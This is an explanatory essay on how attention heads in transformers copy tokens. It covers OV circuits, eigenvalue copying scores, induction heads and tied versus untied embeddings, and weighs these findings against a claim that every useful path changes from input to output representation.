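# Copying and induction in transformers, and whether they need a change from input to output representation

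## The claim that every useful path changes from input to output

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Very often the token a model predicts is one it has already read. Suppose a story has a lighthouse keeper named Zelmira in its first paragraph and, a page later, the words "the boy ran up the stairs to find". A good model will now give the name a high probability. The name may have come up a handful of times in the training text, or never, so general knowledge of English is little help, and the earlier mention is the only thing that could have supplied the answer. (A name this rare would really take up several tokens. One is enough to follow the argument.)

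Researchers call this copying, and they know a good deal about the parts of a model that do it. Copying is an awkward case for the general idea that the early part of a neural network represents the input, the late part represents the output, and any useful chain of computation has to pass from one kind of representation to the other. In most predictions, this change is easy to picture. Given "the capital of France is", a model takes in a country and outputs a city. But with Zelmira, the token read and the token predicted are the same, so it is not obvious what, if anything, has to change in between.

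### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and its embedding matrix, W_E, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. To read a text, the model looks up the vector of every token in it, which gives one vector per position. Each layer then computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

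Because the residual stream is a sum, anything added to it, including the original token embedding, stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this by reading part of the stream and writing back its negative, but the architecture doesn't require it. In principle, a token's embedding can pass through every layer unchanged.

Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. The attention part consists of several attention heads that run side by side, and these are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head working at position i gives each position j, from the start of the text up to i itself, a weight a_ij, and the weights add up to one. The head multiplies the residual stream at each of those positions by a matrix, W_OV, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at i:

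output at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a_ij × W_OV x_j

The attention weights come from the head's QK circuit, which compares the vector at i with the vector at j and so determines where the head looks. The OV circuit, which contains W_OV, determines what the head moves and how that affects the output. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separate. A head could keep the same attention pattern and move different information. Each head reads the source through a bottleneck of, often, 64 or 128 numbers, so it can move only part of what the residual stream holds there.

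Attention heads can only read from the current position and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The model predicts the next token from that position. In the story, a head or series of heads has to move the name Zelmira from the first paragraph to the position of the word "find".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron measures how strongly the stream matches a learned pattern, applies a non-linear function to the result, and adds a learned vector to the stream in proportion to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a kind of memory lookup, with the pattern as the key and the added vector as the stored value.

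After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

All this adding has a useful consequence. If the final vector is a sum, so are the logits, and one can ask what each ingredient contributed. Take a model with two layers, one attention head in each and no MLPs. Ignore the normalisation steps that real models include, treat the attention weights as given, and write x for the embedded text, A for the W_OV of the head in layer one and B for the W_OV of the head in layer two. Ferrando and colleagues multiply such a model out into four terms:

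logits = W_U x + W_U A x + W_U B x + W_U B A x

Each term, read from right to left, is a path, a chain of components from an input token to the logits. The embedding can go straight to the unembedding, through either head alone, or through both heads in turn.

The term W_U x is the direct path. Elhage and colleagues explain its use with a transformer that has no layers, which computes W_U W_E. Its only input is the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which. Their example is that "Obama" often follows "Barack". They add that the unembedding, despite its name, should not be expected to be the inverse of the embedding. Even with no layers, a trained transformer normally outputs a different token from its input.

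MLPs are non-linear, so a model that has them can't be decomposed into matrix products in the same way, although its components' direct contributions to the logits still add up. A token can also affect the prediction without any path carrying it to the output, by changing where a head attends.

### The signifier divide

Joshua Clancy makes the general claim in *What's in the Box?!*, a long essay on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety discussion takes place. The essay is about what Clancy calls learning networks, which include neural networks, gene regulation and the economy.

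Clancy argues that because training scores a network's outputs, a part of the network is valuable to the degree that it improves the score. To do that, the part has to lie on a pathway from input to output, pick up something useful about the input, and have a useful effect on the output. Clancy also argues that a representation inside the network has to model something outside it, which can only be what comes in or what the network does. From this Clancy deduces that a trained network without loops has a division somewhere along it. Representations make most sense in terms of the input before the division and in terms of the output after it. Clancy calls this the signifier divide, and holds that anyone following a valuable pathway is "guaranteed to cross the signifier divide at some point".

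The transition claim is that every useful path through a transformer changes from representing the input to representing the output. It applies a more general idea about networks, in which pathways of different lengths each have their own transition. The transition can be sharp, as in a toy robot with the rule "see a big moving thing, run away", or gradual, as in networks that turn input into output by small continuous steps.

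Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, but they start from something much more concrete and measure the shift layer by layer. The residual stream at any position begins as the embedding of the current token and has to end up predicting the next one, so it must shift at some depth, however gradually. This describes a position, whereas the transition claim is about a path, and the difference matters for copying. At the position of "find", the stream starts as "find" and ends as "Zelmira", but the path that brought the name there began with "Zelmira" in the first paragraph.

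Clancy also argues from the reuse of behaviours. Walking is useful in many situations, and it is far more efficient for a network to learn one way of walking and connect every situation to it than to learn a separate way for each. Training also tends to build on what is already there, so even sidestepping an obstacle is more likely to be a small adjustment to the existing walking module than a new module. If twenty unrelated situations feed into a neuron that sets off running, Clancy thinks it more sensible to say that the neuron represents running than that it represents the twenty situations, much as a good programmer would name the function "run". This also gives a clue to where the divide between input and output representations lies, since unrelated inputs should converge there on a common unit.

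The argument extends fairly easily to language models, because a huge number of contexts have the same next word. It shows that output-side representations are useful, but not that every useful path must run through one. Clancy acknowledges that real networks are messy and keep redundant parts. Only the deduction about the two sources of representations could justify the word "guaranteed".

That deduction assumes less than it seems to. Saying that a representation makes most sense in terms of the input only means that it is easier to describe by the input than by the output. If the earliest representation on a path is easier to describe by the input and the last is easier to describe by the output, there has to be a change somewhere in between, whatever the network is doing. There could be more than one change, and later in the essay Clancy allows for smaller divides on either side of the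 main one.

### Telling one side from the other

Clancy suggests finding out which side of the divide a unit is on by describing it both by what it responds to and by what it causes, and seeing which description is causally simpler. An early neuron in a vision network might respond to curves. It also affects the network's final answer, but describing that effect would require many conditions, whereas "responds to curves" is short and accurate. A neuron near the end of an image-generating network might make a curve appear in a certain spot. A list of the 60,000 inputs that cause it to fire would also be correct, but close to meaningless.

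This works well for curves, but less well for units that are simple at both ends. An MLP neuron in a transformer responds to a pattern and adds a vector. If the pattern is a plain fact about the text and the vector mostly raises the score of one token, both have short descriptions. Clancy places units that connect a recognition to a response in a "prescription niche", and leaves open whether the change inside them is gradual or abrupt. Copying a name raises the same difficulty more clearly, because "the text contained Zelmira" and "the next token is Zelmira" are about equally simple.

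Clancy's other criterion is how much information a unit holds about the input and the output. As units combine into more abstract ones, each holds more information about the input than the units it draws on. Past the divide, the amount falls because many situations can trigger the same response. Someone who saw only the running neuron fire couldn't tell whether the cause was a bear or a departing bus. Information about the output follows the same pattern in reverse, rising upstream from the output as far as the divide and falling beyond it.

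This has to be a claim about single units, because a whole layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer it computes from. At one position in a transformer, that information can rise, since heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. The fall is less certain. The residual stream keeps what is added to it unless something cancels it, so one position can hold both a finished prediction and a record of what led to it, in different parts of the same vector. Measuring the information in the whole stream might therefore show no fall, even if every individual path had changed from input to output representation. Clancy gives the criterion in general terms and does not work through the transformer case. These difficulties are inferences from the architecture.

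### Pathways without a divide

Clancy says that some networks have no divide. The output of an image classifier ("cat", "dog") is itself a representation of the input, so the later layers have no separate output to represent. Clancy writes this as y = x*, where x is the input, y is the output and the star means "a representation of". The reverse case, x = y*, is the generator in a generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into a believable picture. The noise has no meaning worth representing, and everything the network represents concerns the picture. Most networks fall between these extremes, and the position of the divide varies with them. It tends to be closer to the output when the input has many more dimensions than the output.

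The rule also applies to sections of a network. If a section's output is only a new representation of its input, the full network's divide between input and output representations must come after that section.

Clancy also describes helper roles, for parts that make things easier for other parts without modelling anything in the outside world. These include noise reduction and "pass along", which means moving information without transforming it or recognising anything in it, sometimes to get around a limitation of the architecture. Fetching a name from an earlier paragraph could fit the description of "pass along", but Clancy defines helpers as outside the core task of turning input into output, and fetching the name is most of that task in the Zelmira example.

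The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the guarantee. If every useful path changes from input to output representation, the useful paths in a good image classifier should too. If y = x* removes the distinction between input and output representations, the guarantee covers only networks whose output is more than a representation of their input. We would then have to decide whether a language model that is copying a name is such a network before applying the guarantee to it.

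Clancy's essay is theoretical and reports no experiments or measurements. Clancy leaves validation to others and notes that the measurements would need software nobody has yet developed. Clancy considers the signifier divide the deduction most likely to run into problems, but doubts that anyone will have to discard it completely.

### Code, content and role

One problem with the claim is that "changing from input to output" can mean several things. Clancy does not distinguish these meanings, but the way a transformer works makes it possible to do so.

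A path may change the code, so that a different vector represents the same token later on the path. An OV circuit can easily do this. For example, it can take in the vector for Zelmira and output a vector that points in another direction but still identifies Zelmira to the component that reads it next.

A path may instead change the content, so that its output represents a different token or feature from its input. The direct path does this when it maps "Barack" to "Obama".

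The remaining possibility is that a vector's role changes along the path. Early on, it records that a token, such as "Zelmira", occurred in the text. By the end, it makes that token likely to come next. A model that treated every record of a past token as a prediction of the next one would keep repeating what it had just read.

Role can change while code and content stay the same. This happens in the transformer with no layers if it is tied, meaning that it uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The vector for Zelmira reaches the unembedding unchanged and is compared with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. If those vectors are of similar length, the best match is Zelmira. The vector that recorded the token at the input now raises the token's score at the output, only because it has reached the unembedding. This is exactly the change the transition claim describes if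 a representation depends on what the rest of the network does with the vector, but nothing has changed if a representation is the vector alone.

Clancy's wording is ambiguous about what changes at the divide. The message passes into "a different representational domain", which suggests new content or at least a new code. But Clancy also sorts representations by role, placing one on the output side if its value comes from the effect it causes and on the input side if its value comes from the situation it recognises.

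A change of role is also the hardest of these changes to observe. One can check for a change of code by comparing vectors at different points on the path. One can check for a change of content on a path through a single head by multiplying out W_U W_OV W_E, which gives a table showing, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises or lowers the logit of the other. A role can't be identified from the vector alone, so one has to find out which later components read the vector and what they do with it.

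## How one attention head copies a token

The simplest part of a transformer that can copy a token is one attention head in a one-layer model. For any given attention weights, a single matrix describes the head's entire effect on the prediction.

### From the attended token to the logits

Write the token at position j as a one-hot vector t_j, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying W_E by t_j picks out the token's embedding, so the first layer receives x_j = W_E t_j. Putting this into the formula for a head's output, and multiplying by W_U, gives the head's contribution to the logits:

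logits from the head at i = sum over all j ≤ i of a_ij × (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j

The product in brackets, M for short, has a column for every token the head might attend to and a row for every token the model might predict. If the head puts all its attention on Zelmira, it adds the Zelmira column of M to the logits. The entry in that column's Zelmira row is the amount this adds to Zelmira's own logit. The diagonal of M contains the corresponding entry for every token, and in a head that copies, these entries are mostly large and positive.

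A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough for an example. Let W_E and W_U both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, so that A is (1, 0, 0) at the input and at the output. Let W_OV be 4 times the identity. M is then also 4 times the identity, with 4s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the text is "A B C", and that at the last position the head gives A 0.9 of its attention and B and C 0.05 each. It adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to the logit of A and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to each of the others. If nothing else contributes to the logits, the softmax gives A a probability of about 94%. (The direct path would contribute something here. It adds 1 to the logit of C, the current token, which brings A down to about 89%.)

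With a real vocabulary, the logits have to be larger. If 50,000 other tokens have logits of zero, a logit of 3.6 gives the copied token a probability of less than 0.1%, and reaching 94% takes a logit of about 13.6. In practice the head doesn't have to produce a logit that large by itself, because other parts of the model rule out most of the alternatives.

The vector for A starts as (1, 0, 0) and reaches the last position as (3.6, 0, 0), which is longer but points the same way and still stands for A. Only its role has changed, as in the tied model with no layers. This toy head is therefore a counterexample to the transition claim if the claim requires a new code or new content, but it fits the claim if a change of role is enough. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a result from a trained head.

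M can't show whether a trained head changes a token's representation, because it covers the full path from input token to output token. A head that leaves the vector unchanged can have the same M as one that turns it into a quite different vector, if the model is untied and its unembedding decodes the new vector correctly. A large diagonal is therefore evidence only that the token's identity was preserved.

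We can't tell much from the attention weights alone either. If W_OV were minus 4 times the identity, the head would attend to A just as strongly but lower A's logit by 3.6. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore scores heads with the same product as in the example, multiplying the attention a position receives by how well the vector moved from there matches the answer token. Earlier methods for finding such heads used attention alone. The paper proves that the two approaches agree if the OV circuit's output is the same at every position, which is far from true of a copying head.

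### Tests for copying

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has about 2.5 billion entries, so researchers need a way to summarize it. Elhage and colleagues looked at several summaries but did not think any defined copying exactly.

One test of whether a head copies is to check the diagonal of the matrix that maps each attended token to its effect on the output logits, which shows whether tokens tend to raise their own logits. A stricter test is how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version counts a token if its own logit is among the few it raises most, since "Ralph" with and without a space in front are different tokens.

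The summary they settled on uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of M is a mixture of tokens that M turns into the same mixture, multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of it very roughly as a set of tokens that raise one another, such as all plural words, or all the spellings of one word. Usually the mixture has negative entries too, which makes it more like two opposed sets, say singular and plural words, each raising its own members and lowering the other's. The score is

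copying score = sum of the eigenvalues / sum of their absolute values

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. A random matrix has a score around zero because it has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Many of its eigenvalues are also complex, which roughly means the matrix rotates one mixture of tokens into another. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the numerator but still count in the denominator, so they pull the score towards zero.

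The score takes little compute because all the non-zero eigenvalues of M are also eigenvalues of a much smaller matrix, 64 by 64 for a head of width 64, obtained by multiplying the same factors in a different order. Researchers still use the score. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) studies a model with one layer and two heads whose task is to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The eigenvalues of one head's OV circuit identify it as a copying head, which amplifies the tokens it attends to without rotating or inverting them. Half of the other head's eigenvalues are complex with negative real parts.

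Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A matrix for two tokens is enough to show this:

M = [[−1, −3], [2, 4]]

The matrix with columns (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so its copying score is a perfect 1. But a head with this matrix favours the second token whichever token it attends to. Attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 2, while attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 3 and raises the second token's by 4.

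This happens because the two eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), point in nearly the same direction. The first token, (1, 0), is the first eigenvector minus twice the second. M leaves the first eigenvector unchanged and doubles the second, so the subtracted part grows and the first entry of the result becomes negative. This couldn't happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles.

The diagonal also gives an incomplete picture, because it leaves out how much each token raises the logits of other tokens. In the matrix [[1, 5], [5, 1]], each token raises its own logit by 1 and the other token's by 5.

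| Matrix | Eigenvalue score | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the identity | 1 | 4, 4, 4 | 3 of 3 |
| [[−1, −3], [2, 4]] | 1 | −1, 4 | 1 of 2 |
| [[1, 5], [5, 1]] | 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0 of 2 |

The eigenvalues of any matrix have the same sum as its diagonal entries, so the eigenvalue score and the average diagonal entry always have the same sign. Neither guarantees anything about a particular token. The strict test is the most direct way to tell whether a path keeps its content, because it checks which token comes out when a given token goes in.

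### What the first copying heads copied

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue score to a one-layer toy model without MLPs, which had 12 heads, each 64 numbers wide. Ten of the 12 were clearly copying, and reading through the largest entries of the matrices by hand gave the same impression. This showed that training readily produces copying heads and that they can make up most of the heads in a small model.

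These heads raised the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. Their QK circuits made them attend mostly to tokens that could plausibly come next. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a skip-trigram, a pattern made up of a token from anywhere earlier in the text, the current token and the predicted token. In copying, the first and third are the same. Such a head could attend from "find" back to Zelmira because names often follow "find". If the story had several characters, though, the head would have little basis for choosing between them.

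Skip-trigrams have a characteristic fault. A head that raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". This happens because the current token ("in" or "at") affects how much the head attends to "keep", but not which logits "keep" raises.

This matters for the change of role. One might imagine a copying head holding a neutral record of Zelmira and converting it into a prediction when the context calls for one. The OV circuit of a single head can't do that, because its effect on the logits depends on the source token alone. Whether this is a good moment to predict the name affects only the attention weight, a single number that multiplies the vector. In a one-layer model, then, the conditions for turning a record into a prediction lie in the QK circuit, outside the path that carries the name. (This,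 too, is an inference from the architecture.)

Some of the heads can copy a word even when its second occurrence is split into different tokens. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows. A fairly uncommon name like " Ralph" can be one token with its space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", without it, for example after an opening quotation mark. Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in this situation. When the current token is "R", these heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

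A reader would call this copying a name, but the relevant entry in M is off the diagonal, in the " Ralph" column and the "alph" row, so a test that checks only whether tokens raise their own logits would miss it. The path has changed its content if content is strictly defined as a token, but under a looser definition it has kept the name and written the part that was still missing.

In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form. If such a head attends to "queen" and makes "her" more likely, the new token differs from the original but carries the same feature, female. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) extends this to meanings, distinguishing heads that repeat a text token by token from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Whether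 the content has changed therefore depends on whether "content" means a token, a word or a feature.

### Copying heads in larger models

M is harder to interpret in a deeper model. A head in layer 20 reads a residual stream to which 19 layers have already added their results, but M is calculated as if the head read a bare embedding and its output went straight to the unembedding.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested how reliable the matrix is in practice. They computed it for every head in six models, including GPT-2 xl and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and scored each head by how often the top output for a token was the same token. For the Llama models, which have a much larger vocabulary, they counted the top three outputs. A head qualified as copying if at least 15% of the tokens tested met this criterion,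 a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones. This threshold is low enough that a head can qualify without putting most tokens first.

They then ran the models on short prompts, such as "This is a document about" followed by the token, and checked which tokens each head's output favoured. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the copying scores from the matrix M had a correlation of 0.73 with what the heads did in normal use. The correlation was 0.95 for a narrower score that covered only names. M therefore predicts quite well what a head will do with a name, even deep inside a large model.

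When Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads with the highest copying scores in Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 100% to 68% on one copying task and to 24% on a name-copying task. Switching off the same number of random heads left accuracy on the first task at 100%. The high-scoring heads matter, but a good deal of copying survived without them, so either the score misses some copying heads or the model has other ways to copy. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads they could classify had functions in more than one category, such as copying and grammar, but in the largest model only 11% did.

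Most of the heads that Elhelo and Geva could classify, for copying or anything else, were in the middle and upper layers. They suggest that early layers may not yet work in terms of the output vocabulary. That would fit the transition claim, but the method itself would produce the same pattern. An early head could copy a token perfectly in a form that only a later head can use, and M would not show this because it passes every head's output through the unembedding.

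A small experiment from 2026 shows another way the matrix can be misleading. Panchal, a computer science student, trained a model on texts by Nietzsche, with single characters as tokens. The model had six layers of four heads. One head in the last layer had an eigenvalue score of 0.615, while no other head scored above 0.35. On the diagonal of this head's matrix, the quotation mark had the strongest effect on itself. Attending to an opening bracket also strongly raised the logit of the closing bracket. The head seemed to have learned that quotation marks and brackets come in pairs.

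Panchal then tried some test sentences and looked at where the head attended. It was an induction head that attended to whichever character had followed the current character earlier in the text, and copied that. At a "c", for example, it would attend to the "a" of an earlier "cat". It did not attend to unpaired quotation marks as such. With brackets, it tended to attend to the latest one, even if the text had already closed it. The OV circuit had the right entry for completing a pair, but the QK circuit didn't direct attention to where that entry would be useful. Panchal cautions that the test used only a few hand-written sentences and that reading attention patterns is weaker evidence than intervening on the model. The score had correctly identified a copying head, but Panchal could not have told from M which tokens the head would copy in practice.

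### Fifty thousand tokens through 64 numbers

Unlike the head in the three-token example, a real head can't pass on every vector intact, because everything it moves has to fit through a bottleneck of, say, 64 numbers. M therefore has a rank of at most 64, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 it cannot be even close to 4 times the identity. How can one head still copy so many different tokens?

M can be split at its narrow point into W_V W_E and W_U W_O. W_V and W_O are the two halves of W_OV, the first reading from the stream and the second writing to it. Each token has a list of 64 numbers that describes it on the way in, its column of W_V W_E, and another that describes it on the way out, its row of W_U W_O. Each entry of M is the dot product of an incoming list and an outgoing list, which measures how well they match. To copy, the head only needs each token's incoming list to match its own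 outgoing list better than it matches the other 49,999 outgoing lists, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the token's embedding.

In principle, two numbers per token would be enough. If 50,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, and each uses the same point for input and output, every token matches itself best. But its neighbours match it almost as well, to within one part in a hundred million, so any noise would swamp the difference.

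Wider heads can separate the attended token from others by a larger margin. If the model gave every token a random direction in 64 dimensions, a typical pair of tokens would overlap by about an eighth of a perfect match, and the closest of 50,000 other tokens would overlap with the attended token by about half. A head that added 20 to the attended token's logit would then add about 10 to the closest token's, and that gap of 10 would make the attended token about 22,000 times more likely than the other. Training can presumably do better than random directions, for instance by giving similar directions only to similar tokens, which would also help explain why copying heads raise the logits of similar tokens. These figures are calculated rather than measured in a real head, but they suggest that 64 numbers are enough to pick out one token if some increase in other tokens' logits is acceptable.

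*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) gives theoretical support for this by proving that the number of associations a matrix can store grows in proportion to its number of parameters. A head of width 64 in a model of width 768 has about 98,000 parameters in its OV circuit, or roughly two for each token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Proportional growth doesn't determine how many parameters each association needs, so this supports only the rough order of magnitude.

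A model can also use several heads for the same job. If two heads attend to the same position and read different parts of the residual stream, together they can carry 128 numbers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports signs of this in heads that attend to the previous token, though it describes the effects as very weak. Most of the heads in one layer took part at least weakly, and they seemed to read from separate parts of the stream and write to parts that overlapped slightly more.

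The evidence that heads share work in general is stronger. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified replacement for one attention layer of an 18-layer transformer. It had 100,000 features, each of which moved a single number between positions and could use any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well.

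Jermyn and colleagues had also expected to find two kinds of attention behaviour: moving a single number, which is enough for a fixed skip-trigram to signal that a particular token occurred, and moving many numbers, which copying arbitrary tokens requires. Grouping features that used the same mixture of heads should then have produced many small groups and a few large ones, but the group sizes formed a smooth range. They present all of this as preliminary, but it fits the examples above. Copying a whole token is at one end of the range and passing on a single feature such as gender is near the other, with no obvious boundary between them.

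### The direct path

The direct path also connects each token to its own logit. Its matrix, W_U W_E, has the same shape as M, so the same tests apply. In the three-token example, this path copied weakly, adding 1 to the logit of the current token. Copying the current token would be a poor way to predict ordinary text, because words seldom occur twice in a row.

Some very small models, trained on strings of letters, learned the opposite. Each string was a random block of six letters repeated four times, so letters recurred often but followed themselves directly only about one time in 26. Three such models, with one or two layers and no MLPs, all had an eigenvalue score close to −1 on the direct path, meaning that each letter lowered its own chance of coming next. This made their predictions worse on the rare strings in which letters did follow themselves, such as AABBCC. For two of the models,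 the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 1.24 and 1.40 to 2.31 on such strings.

A tied model could not have learned to prevent immediate repeats on the direct path alone, because a matrix multiplied by its own transpose has no negative eigenvalues. An untied model can, and the plain one-layer model in this experiment did so while also copying. Its heads raised the logits of recent letters, while its direct path prevented the current letter from appearing twice in a row. Both used the same embeddings, so whether a letter's embedding raised or lowered that letter's logit depended on the path it took.

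## Whether a token has the same code at the input and the output

A copying head can make the right token more likely without passing on the vector it read. A model with only two tokens, A and B, is enough to show this. Suppose its embedding and unembedding matrices hold these vectors:

| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

If a head attends to A and passes the vector on unchanged, the unembedding receives (1, 0). Each token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding vector, so A's logit is 0 and B's is −1. If the head attends to B, the unembedding receives (0, 1), so A's logit is 1 and B's is 0. A's logit is higher by 1 whichever token the head attends to, so the head isn't copying.

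Now suppose the head's OV circuit rotates every vector 90 degrees anticlockwise. A's embedding becomes (0, 1), which is A's unembedding vector, and B's embedding becomes (−1, 0), which is B's unembedding vector. The attended token gets a logit of 1 and the other gets 0. The head therefore copies perfectly, even though it changes each token's code from its embedding to its unembedding vector.

In a tied model, the results for the same two heads would be reversed. If A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1) at both the input and the output, the head that changes nothing copies perfectly, and the rotating head turns A into B.

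The difference between the two codes is more than a choice of axes. Rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every component to match, would leave the model's behaviour as it was (setting normalisation aside). But this would turn embeddings and unembeddings together, so each token's two vectors would stay at right angles. Their angle also matters to the prediction, because the dot product of a token's two vectors is its entry on the diagonal of the direct path, W_U W_E. In a tied model that entry is always positive, because it is the squared length of the token's vector. An untied model can keep its direct path from favouring immediate repeats by setting the two vectors at right angles or further apart. (This is an inference from the arithmetic.)

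### A copying matrix as a sum of links

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, give an account of how a head can translate one code into another. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors. Take an input vector u of length one and an output vector v. The matrix v uᵀ turns u into v, and turns any vector at right angles to u into zero. Adding up many such links stores many pairs in one matrix:

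W = sum over i and j of α_ij × v_j u_iᵀ

Here α_ij is the strength of the link from input i to output j. A matrix that copies needs only the links from each token to itself. Writing w_E(k) for the embedding of token k and w_U(k) for its unembedding vector, it is

W_copy = sum over all tokens k of w_U(k) w_E(k)ᵀ

In the two-token model, the link for A is [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and the link for B is [[0, −1], [0, 0]]. Their sum, [[0, −1], [1, 0]], is the 90-degree rotation. In the tied version of the model, the links sum to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

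A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the embeddings can't all be orthogonal. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, with a typical overlap of about one over the square root of the number of dimensions. With embeddings like these, reading token k returns its unembedding vector plus a small multiple of every other token's.

Bietti and colleagues also show why training would produce such a matrix. Suppose W sits between fixed embeddings and unembeddings, and the model has to predict one token from another. Each step of gradient descent then adds links to W from the embedding of the token read to the unembedding vectors of possible next tokens. The links are positive for tokens the model gave too little probability and negative for tokens it gave too much. This process doesn't require the two codes to resemble each other, so copying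 into a different code should be no harder to learn than copying into the same one.

They tested the account on a simplified two-layer transformer with one head per layer and a vocabulary of 65 characters. In each training string, certain characters always had the same successor, but the successor changed from string to string, so the model had to copy it from earlier in the string. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and unembeddings at random values. They also froze W_V, the half of the copying head's OV circuit that reads from the stream, and trained only W_O, the half that writes to it. For this head to copy, W_O has to become

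W_O = sum over all tokens k of w_U(k) (W_V w_E(k))ᵀ

A token therefore has three codes in the head: its embedding, the vector W_V produces from that embedding, and its unembedding vector. To check whether W_O links the second code to the third, Bietti and colleagues applied W_O to each token's second code and counted how often the best-matching unembedding vector was the token's own. In this model, W_O could learn to translate between the two codes while the attention weights were still close to uniform, and the attention matrices learned nothing useful until it had.

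The experiment shows that copying works between unrelated codes. It can't show that ordinary training makes the codes unrelated, because these started random and stayed that way. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), a theoretical paper that uses the same sum of links, also assumes random embeddings. But in learned embeddings, tokens with related meanings or spellings tend to have similar vectors.

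### What early layers do to the embedding

A head in the first layer reads a token's embedding, plus any vector the model adds to mark the token's position. A head in a later layer reads a sum that also includes what earlier layers have written at that position.

These additions can hide the embedding without removing it. In the tied two-token model, suppose a position starts with A's vector, (1, 0), and the first layer adds (0, 3). The result, (1, 3), matches B better than A, by 3 to 1. A later head that copied the whole vector would mostly copy B. To copy A, the head would have to pick out the part of the sum that came from the original token, which it could do here by reading only the first number.

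Using different codes makes it easier to tell the current token from the previous one. In the model of Bietti and colleagues, the first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes a record of it at the current position. If the head wrote the previous token's embedding unchanged, the position would hold the sum of two embeddings, with nothing to mark which token was current. Instead, the head's random OV matrix turns the previous token's embedding into a vector nearly at right angles to every embedding. The copying head in the second layer has links only from the original embeddings, so it mostly ignores this record. A change of code can therefore mark a token as the previous one, rather than prepare it for the output.

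An OV circuit is linear, so it transforms each vector in the sum separately. It can turn "A and B" into "the vector for A plus the vector for B", but it can't produce a new vector for the combination. Bietti and colleagues point out that producing one requires a non-linear component, such as an MLP. An early MLP might, for example, add one vector for "plasma" after "blood" and a different one for "plasma" after "fusion". A later head could then copy the word from its original embedding, from the vector the MLP added, or from both.

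It is hard to tell which of these the copying heads in large models use, because neither Bietti and colleagues' toy model nor the work on reading intermediate layers measures it in a trained model's weights. Elhelo and Geva's results suggest that the original embedding still matters to some extent, because matrices calculated from bare embeddings predicted how heads deep inside a model treat names. Those predictions should have failed if early layers had replaced the embedding with something unrelated.

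### Comparing the two matrices in trained models

Many small models use a single matrix for both input and output, because tying saves parameters and the saving matters most when a model is small. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the input and output matrices hold 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but only 9% in the 2.8-billion one. (Pythia is a family of untied research models from EleutherAI, a non-profit lab.) The Qwen3 family ties its matrices in models of up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the tied models, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 among the untied ones.

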